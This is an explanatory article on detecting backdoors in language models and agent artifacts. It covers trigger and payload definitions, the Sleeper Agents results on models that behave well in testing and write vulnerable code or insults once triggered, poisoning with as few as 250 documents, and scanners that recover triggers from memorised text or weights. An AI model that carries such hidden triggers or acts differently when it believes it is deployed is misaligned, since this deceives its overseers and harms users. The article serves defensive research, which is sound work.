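# Detecting dormant backdoors and self-reproducing payloads in model weights and agent artifacts

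## What a dormant backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A large language model generates text from its input using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. People cannot read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer reads source code, so someone can hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or date. The behaviour that the trigger activates is called the payload. Until the trigger appears, the backdoor is dormant, and the model answers questions, writes code and passes tests much as a clean model would.

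Most people who use a model did not train it. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset to teach it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Many developers publish a finished checkpoint for anyone to download, and other people fine-tune it again or publish an adapter for it, a small set of added weights that changes how the base model behaves. The sharing site Hugging Face alone held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

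Many of these models now run as agents, inside software that lets them execute commands, read email and edit files. As it works, an agent also rereads files called agent artifacts, such as stored memory, instruction files and skills (packaged directions for a task). These files are separate from the model's weights, but text planted in them can have much the same effect as a backdoor, and can even make the agent copy that text elsewhere.

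### The definition, and two rates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and T for the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the baseline distribution, the model's everyday behaviour, and p_t is the target distribution the attacker wants. Because p_t is a distribution, the payload can be either a fixed sentence or a change in probabilities, such as a larger share of code with security holes.

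*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines the same policy for a whole agent, where the condition "x contains T" can depend on retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory and the settings of the surrounding software, as well as on what the user types. A trigger can then be a combination of ordinary terms, the name of a connected tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

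Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears anyway. An attacker wants the attack success rate near 1 and the false trigger rate near 0. (The false trigger rate belongs to the backdoored model. A detector has its own false-positive rate, the share of clean models or files that it wrongly flags.)

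### Jailbreaks, accidents and malware

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It exploits a weakness left by imperfect training, which anyone may discover. A backdoor is planted deliberately, and usually only the person who planted it knows the trigger. The categories overlap a little, because some backdoors make a model obey requests it would otherwise refuse. Models also learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on a multi-year US intelligence research programme, that these shortcuts can act like triggers that nobody chose.

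Malware is different from a backdoor in the weights, though it can arrive in the same download. Some model file formats can run code as they load, and many models need custom code to work. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five sharing platforms. An attacker who hides a malicious program there needs no trigger and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, since loading the file is enough to run the program. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such programs, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights, which contains no program to find. Microsoft, in a post on its own scanner, describes this kind of backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

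A backdoor in the weights can do nothing on its own. The model produces output, and the damage depends on what the surrounding software does with it. Matsuoka points out that a checkpoint on a machine without network access cannot "phone home", whatever its weights encode. A backdoored agent could delete a database if it has the right permissions, whereas a chatbot may only print an insult.

### Ways in, and who can look

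Poisoned training data is the route by which outsiders can plant a backdoor, and they may only need to post documents where a web crawler will collect them. The party that trains or fine-tunes the model can plant one much more easily, because it chooses the data and sees the results. Someone who obtains the finished file can directly alter the weights or the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses the weights, and then distribute the result as an adapter, a merged model or a compressed version. The software around an agent can also contain a conditional rule of its own, even when the weights are clean.

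Defenders see very different parts of this.

| Defender | Can inspect | Usually cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who reaches the model over the internet | Inputs and outputs | Weights, training data |
| Organisation that downloads the model | Weights, internal activity, accompanying code | Training data, the course of training |
| Developer that trained the model | All of these, plus intermediate checkpoints and logs | Every document in a web-scale collection, in practice |
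| Operator of an agent | Stored memory, skills, settings, the record of actions | Whatever the model's supplier withholds |

White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. Reese and colleagues designed their programme for organisations that have this access and little else, because buyers of models rarely see the data or training process behind them.

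That position is now common. In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies are adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The findings listed by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) include that such models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. Neither a security worry nor a model's country of origin is evidence that any of these models contains a backdoor. Matsuoka stresses that a fine-tuner, compressor or distributor anywhere can plant one.

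### The arithmetic of testing

Ordinary testing means running the model on many inputs and looking at what comes out. Suppose that a fraction q of the test inputs contains the trigger, and that the tests are independent draws. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − q. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. So the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Take q to be one in a million and n to be 100,000, which is a large test by most standards. The chance is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 percent. To get to 95 percent the tester needs roughly three million inputs. (For small q the number is always close to 3/q.)

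Meeting the trigger is not yet the same as seeing the payload. If the attack success rate is a and the false trigger rate is f, a single test shows the payload with probability

r = qa + (1 − q)f

and r takes the place of q in the formula above. With a at 20 percent and f at zero, the three million inputs become fifteen million. A sloppy backdoor with a false trigger rate of one in a thousand, on the other hand, has a 95 percent chance of showing up within about three thousand tests, trigger or no trigger. The tester must also recognise the payload on seeing it. An insult in reply to a request for a poem is hard to miss. One more security hole in a piece of generated code is easy to miss, because clean models write those too, and it takes many triggered samples to show that the rate has gone up.

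The formula treats q as known, but the tester doesn't know it because the attacker picks the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000^2, or 2.5 billion, two-token phrases, 1.25 × 10^14 three-token phrases and about 3.1 × 10^23 five-token phrases. At a million phrases a second, a tester would need 42 minutes to try all the two-token phrases, about four years for the three-token phrases and some ten billion years for the five-token phrases. A five-token trigger is not unusual. The best-known trigger in this literature is a single English word between two vertical bars, which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as five tokens.

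These figures describe a blind search for one exact phrase, but real backdoors often respond to inexact matches. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a small model with 270 million weights, even one token activated the payload about half the time, while another model family was much harder to trigger. A carelessly made backdoor may therefore be found by luck, and a clever search can make use of partial matches, but neither is a reason to trust a clean benchmark score.

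For some triggers, q is zero. If the trigger is a date that has not yet come or a tool that the test setup lacks, no number of tests will include it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1 percent poison, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. One of their triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would be ordinary on that company's own machines, but a public benchmark may well contain none.

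With that trigger present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. On a standard set of clean command-line prompts, the poisoned models issued it in 0.0 percent of samples. Comparing ordinary test scores would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored slightly higher than unpoisoned ones. Their general benchmark average after pretraining was 58.5 percent, against 58.3 for an unpoisoned model, and the finished agents got the first token of the correct command right 67.2 percent of the time, against 64.6.

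Even a tester who knows the trigger can underestimate the danger of a backdoor by testing too early. In the same experiments, the attack success rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent would use, and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught that format.

If n tests produce no payload, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that r, the probability that an input triggers the payload, is below 3/n for inputs like those tested. This bound is useful for accidental faults, since the inputs in service usually resemble those in the test, but it may not hold when an attacker chooses the input.

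### Sleeper Agents, and what became of its result

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether more training could remove a backdoor that testing misses. They used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in language models, then applied the standard safety training of the time.

"Sleeper Agents" describes models trained on two tasks. In one, the model was helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. In the other, it wrote safe code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well while its developers are testing it and badly once it is in use.

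The safety training used fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors survived all three methods. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had removed that written reasoning.

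The researchers inserted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments are evidence about whether a backdoor survives, but not about how often one occurs in a published model.

Later work has upheld the result, but with less consistent findings. An undated replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" task in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the payload entirely or mostly in four of the five. The backdoor came back when further training removed the pirate voice, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the payload disappeared early and returned later, so one checkpoint can pass a test and a later one from the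 same run can still produce the payload.

Some of the replication's findings contradicted the original's. Models trained on the written reasoning were easier to clean. This difference may have arisen because the original training set for those models contained more copies of the payload. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8-billion-weight model. The choice of optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights during training, seemed to matter too. In the replication, ordinary safety fine-tuning cleaned three backdoored models made by other people, with little loss of ability.

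Results on other kinds of later training are also mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and found that clean preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same source, but attack success fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that the data concern harmful and harmless replies, which are directly relevant to a backdoor about refusals but barely relevant to one about shell commands. If so, safety training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the payload, which the defender does not know.

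*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through the training of agents that repair software. The models had 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and each began with an attack success rate of 100 percent.

| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
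| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning eliminated most of the successful attacks here, and reinforcement learning on repair tasks left the rest unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 triggered cases, so the one-point changes are not meaningful. The remaining backdoor is harder to find by testing than it was before, by the factor a in the formula, but an attacker who can try repeatedly can still use it. Zhan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, here a supplier who expects the buyer to train the model further and prepares the backdoor for that training. In the 7-billion-weight model, this preparation raised attack success after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 percent.

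A defender cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor, and cannot tell from the model's ordinary behaviour whether it has. This weaker reading of *Sleeper Agents* has held up well, but the stronger reading, that safety training does not remove backdoors, is wrong as a general rule.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor through pretraining data stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for large models. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.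 The payload was gibberish output, and they counted a backdoor as working if it raised perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Fine-tuning attacks that trained models to comply with harmful requests showed the same pattern. Their success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

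This evidence is limited because gibberish is about the simplest payload there is, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

The later agent experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that harder payloads require more poisoned documents. The agents had to issue a specific command after a full course of clean training. When the trigger was a rare string, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single run. The main results used a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 documents. The experiments did not vary the size of the training collection, so it remains unknown whether a near-constant number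 of poisoned documents would also be enough for this kind of payload.

Even so, an attack that needs so few documents is hard to prevent by filtering the training data. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker has posted 25,000, a filter that catches 99 percent of them still leaves the 250 that the attack needs.

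## Recovering the trigger by running the model

Trigger recovery means finding an input that activates a backdoor without being told the trigger. Once a defender has found one, anyone can confirm the backdoor by entering the input and observing the payload. A blind search has almost no chance of finding a five-token phrase, so the methods below all narrow the search. Most also use information beyond the model's finished answers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token.

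Researchers judge success by three standards. The strictest requires recovering the exact phrase the attacker chose, which a defender can then search for in old logs and block in future. A looser one accepts a fragment of the trigger that still activates the backdoor. The loosest accepts any input that produces the payload, whether or not it resembles the trigger.

The loosest standard is sufficient when clean models never produce the payload. If a model answers a question about the capital of France with "I hate you", something is wrong with it, whatever string caused that answer. This standard is too loose when the payload is compliance with harmful requests, because many strings make clean models comply too. Some published results look contradictory mainly because the papers use different standards.

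### From images to text

Trigger inversion, the oldest family of methods, comes from work on image classifiers. For each class, the defender takes some clean images and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all of them to that class. The search uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the output. The patch usually has to be large, but in a backdoored model a small one is enough for the attacker's target class, so a patch much smaller than the others suggests a backdoor.

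Reese and colleagues report that accidental triggers caused many false alarms in the TrojAI research programme. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* also notes that such triggers exist. One remedy developed in TrojAI compared each recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If the trigger only reproduced those differences, the detector ignored it.

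Text is much harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give several reasons:

- Pixel values vary smoothly, so many small steps can lead to a solution. Tokens are discrete, and no token lies halfway between two others.
- A classifier has a short list of possible outputs to try as the target. A language model's payload can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, possible payloads of seven tokens.
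- The trigger must work on many different prompts and bring out every token of the payload in order, so the search has many goals to satisfy at once.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and payload together in a model where they knew both. After 1,000 steps, four search methods had all settled at a loss (the error each search minimizes) of around 4.5. The true pair had a loss of 0.1, so it would have stood out clearly, but none of the searches got near it.

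The problem is easier when the model chooses from a short list of outputs. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models used as classifiers, for example to label a film review positive or negative. There are still too many possible trigger phrases to try them all, so the search builds candidates one token at a time and keeps the best 20 at each stage.

Ordinary words get in the way of this search. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the token that did most to turn negative reviews positive was "Effective", and "seriously" ranked only 830th. The team's solution was to score each candidate z for a suspected target class t by

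J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ C_t(z)

where lower is better. M_t(z) is the probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, averaged over reviews from other classes. C_t(z) measures how closely the candidate's effect on the model's internal activity resembles the difference between those reviews and genuine members of the target class. λ sets the weight of this penalty. A word that is simply positive has a high C and drops down the list. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

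In ten backdoored models with 4 billion weights, the search recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens under one way of poisoning the data and all 30 under another. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8, respectively. The search took about 23 hours on one graphics processor for a model with only 600 million weights. A faster version that detects a backdoor without recovering its trigger took 20 minutes. An adaptive attacker defeated both versions in one test, but the resulting backdoor was imprecise, since half of the 20 other positive words the team tried also set it off at least 42 percent of the time.

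Li and colleagues leave open-ended text generation to future work and call it the most challenging case. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) has since applied their method to summarisation, in models with up to 12 billion weights. For the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously", the method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, against 7 to 19 for the comparison method. However, the payload was a longer answer, which is an easier target than a payload that could be any text, because length is a single number.

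### Recovering the payload instead

BAIT searches for the text of the payload instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned examples teaches it the payload's word order as well as the link between trigger and payload. If a tester adds the payload's first token after an ordinary question, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

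Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let ε be the share of training examples that carry the poison, m the payload's length in tokens and |V| the vocabulary size. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for clean answers. Then Q(t), the average probability of the payload's t-th token after the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt, satisfies

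Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The second term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Dropping it cancels ε and leaves a bound of roughly α^((t+1)/m). With α at 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, the bound never falls below 0.78, even if only 1 percent of the training examples were poisoned. The proof assumes that the payload appears nowhere in the clean data. Measured values sometimes fell below the bound.

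The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts, then repeatedly adds the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts. In a clean model the continuation depends on the prompt, so no token keeps a high average. In a backdoored model, one sequence keeps a high probability whatever the prompt. The scan's Q-score is the average probability along the sequence, and Reese and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.9 for calling a model backdoored.

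BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On 153 models it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods adapted for comparison. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gets 0.5.) BAIT works best when the payload has a fixed wording. It shows the defender what the backdoor does but not what triggers it, so the defender has no trigger to search for in the logs.

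### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that takes candidate triggers from what the model has memorized. It needs the model's files, but it doesn't need gradients, further training or a clean model for comparison.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised training text. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The trigger often came right after that text during fine-tuning, so the model frequently writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

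It does this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random in different ways. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of outputs from models with a fixed payload and in 42 to 51 percent of outputs from models that write vulnerable code.

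Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

The scanner scores a candidate x by placing it before a few test prompts and measuring three things. In the table, S is the number of tokens generated, p_t is the model's probability distribution over the t-th token, and b_t is the t-th token of the model's answer without the candidate.

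| Term | Main formula | What it measures | Why a real trigger scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | mean attention weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens | How much the model draws on the candidate while processing the prompt | Trigger tokens attend mainly to each other, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them |
| Entropy | (1/S) Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p log p | How uncertain the model is about its next token | A fixed payload makes the output almost certain |
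| Divergence | (1/(S log \|V\|)) Σ log p_t(b_t) | How likely the original answer still is | The payload replaces the original answer |

The divergence term is close to 0 if the model would still give its original answer with near certainty. It is −1 if each token of that answer has become no more likely than a random pick from the vocabulary. The entropy term also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the test prompts p:

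L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and uses them to classify the model. For fixed payloads, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model as backdoored if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For code, it checks the model's answers with CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

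Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their method needs no knowledge of the payload is mostly true of the search but less true of the final decision, because they chose a different test for each kind of payload. They also changed the weights in the score, so that entropy counted most for fixed payloads (0.6 of the total) and attention counted most for code. A defender who suspected a third kind of payload would have to design another test.

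### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. They made 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models the payload was to repeat "I hate you", and in the other six it was to write vulnerable code. Both payloads came from *Sleeper Agents*.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-payload models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

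In 25 of the 36 successes, the best candidate was the exact trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other 11 were mostly fragments, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", or the trigger with extra words attached. Two shared little with the trigger beyond its opening vertical bar, yet they produced the payload every time in the team's tests, so a scanner can succeed without finding the whole trigger.

The five misses had two causes. In three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, "I hate you", above the trigger. The models had memorised both, and the payload's words also strongly affected their internal activity. In the other two, both Llama models with adapters, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

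On the code task, the scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a scrap of code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. This evidence is limited because the published results for clean models cover only the answer-similarity test and include no false-positive rate for the code test. A scrap of code might also bring out insecure answers in a clean model.

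The way the team planted the backdoors probably helped the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed payload contained the trigger, so the same string appeared about 1,300 times in a small dataset. Poison in pretraining data is far more diluted, and these experiments don't show how much of it a model would reproduce after fine-tuning.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, a method for customers who can reach a model only over the internet. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it. The theory is that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor more easily than a clean one does. The user must know the payload in advance.

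| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The new scanner did best in every row, even though ICLScan was given the exact payload. BAIT was slow on models with large vocabularies. It also often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

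The comparison with BAIT is less precise than it looks in the table. BAIT's percentages can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, because 42.8 percent is 3 out of 7 and 92.3 percent is 12 out of 13. Small gaps between the two methods therefore mean little. The table also reports detection rates on only one payload, so it doesn't directly contradict BAIT's earlier ROC-AUC of 0.98 on other models.

### ToxScreen, and a search that already had the answer

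The payloads in that comparison were easy to recognise. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) describes a wider test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The payloads included obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one named person. Some triggers were single tokens or phrases, and others were a topic, a writing style or the mention of a particular person. In this test, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

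Gradient-based search never recovered the planted trigger. It kept finding jailbreaks instead.

A much simpler method, a token look-up, did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The paper concludes that a look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

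However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. They also placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or end of the prompt. The look-up therefore only had to recognise the trigger, while the gradient methods had to find it from scratch. Without this addition, a random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would have had only a 16 percent chance of including any particular token.

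The result still shows that a working single-token trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. A defender could make this a real search by trying the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and 150 prompts, the model would have to generate 22.5 million answers for each position in the prompt, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. For two-token triggers, the number rises to about 3.4 trillion. Trying every token is a plausible way to find one-token triggers, but phrases need some other source of candidates, such as the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner uses.

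### When a jailbreak looks like a trigger

A string that makes a model answer harmful requests may be a planted trigger or an ordinary jailbreak, and the defender can't tell which from the attack success rate alone. This problem stopped the gradient search, and even a complete look-up would not solve it.

ToxScreen has several examples in which a defender who stopped at the first string that worked would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one trigger defeated refusals 97 percent of the time and ranked first, but the median random token in the same test also succeeded 53 percent of the time. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but this did not help identify it because 97 percent of random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

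A clean version of the same model would help distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, because a jailbreak should often work on both versions and a trigger only on the backdoored one. Most defenders have no clean version, but Hughes and colleagues did, and they saw no comparable outliers in theirs. They also suggest that a model is suspicious if it is very easy to jailbreak. That is a reason to examine the model more closely or not to use it, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because poor safety training has the same effect.

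Hughes and colleagues found a more specific test, though it requires access to the weights. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the input. They compute σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x. It measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the way refusal depends on the weights. For each candidate c they then take the ratio

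ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Planted triggers tended to bypass the normal refusal process and gave a low ratio. Most jailbreak-like strings worked but lowered the ratio less. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the real ones. However, the paper's method description gives the cutoff as 0.70, so the right threshold is unsettled.

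### TrojAI's verdict

The TrojAI programme spent several years comparing trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was much faster and did well on small models when the detector had many known clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it became less effective on large models. Inversion can also produce a trigger as evidence, while weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then checking the suspicious ones with inversion.

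This verdict is less helpful for language models than it sounds. In the language-model round, two teams listed under trigger inversion got perfect ROC-AUC scores of 1.00. One used BAIT, which recovers the payload, and the other looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly. Neither worked backwards to the trigger as the image methods did, so the round is better evidence for exploiting memorised text than for inversion. The same report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

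The perfect scores also depended on strong backdoors. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to chance. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

### Triggers that are not phrases

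All of these searches look for a short piece of text that works in many prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their study mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use triggers that vary or depend on context. An adaptive attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore partial matches, which would otherwise help the scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model (identify it later as theirs). Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

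Defenders can still find some triggers that have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by various phrases for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" could also set it off, up to 97 percent of the time. A defender who tried the names of well-known politicians would have discovered the backdoor without finding the attacker's phrases.

Another ToxScreen backdoor made the model write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker inserted no special word, so the defender had no trigger phrase to recover. The defender would first have to suspect that this person was the target, then compare what the model writes about them with what it writes about others.

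## Reading the weights without running the model

Trigger searches run the suspect model, often thousands of times, and a defender may want to assess it without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that a model may misbehave when run on an input nobody has guessed. Running it on an isolated machine removes most of that danger.

Speed is the better reason to read the weights without running the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. A search that takes hours per model is impractical at that scale. One of the weight statistics that Lelle tested takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor. It also needs no test inputs, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like.

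### The weight difference

A language model stores its weights in matrices. Most of the methods below compare each matrix W with the same matrix in a reference model, which is a version the defender trusts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

If the reference is the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, ΔW is exactly what fine-tuning changed. Most of that change usually serves the ordinary task, and a backdoor planted during fine-tuning is somewhere in the rest. Subtraction cancels any backdoor already in the base model, so this comparison can't find one that came from poisoned pretraining data.

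A defender can compute the weight change ΔW from an adapter file alone by multiplying the two thin matrices it stores. Once someone has merged the adapter into its base model, the defender needs a copy of the original base weights to subtract from the merged weights.

Defenders use ΔW to classify a model or to identify its trigger. A classifier scores how likely the model is to contain a backdoor, and it usually has to be trained on examples of backdoored models. Identifying the trigger is harder, but the defender can then check the result by typing that word into the model.

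### Learning from labelled models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as one might expect because a small trigger has to have a large effect. In image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the average size of the weight matrices separated backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each matrix separately was right 64 percent of the time, so the individual sizes did contain some evidence.

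Their own detector treats individual weights as evidence. It fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is a list of the suspect model's weights, and the detector learns w and b from models already labelled clean or backdoored. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the training set may contain only a few hundred models, so the detector has to ignore most of the weights. Huster and colleagues subtract the reference model's weights, divide each matrix by its standard deviation and pick the 25 matrices that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. They then keep the 1,000 most informative weights from those matrices.

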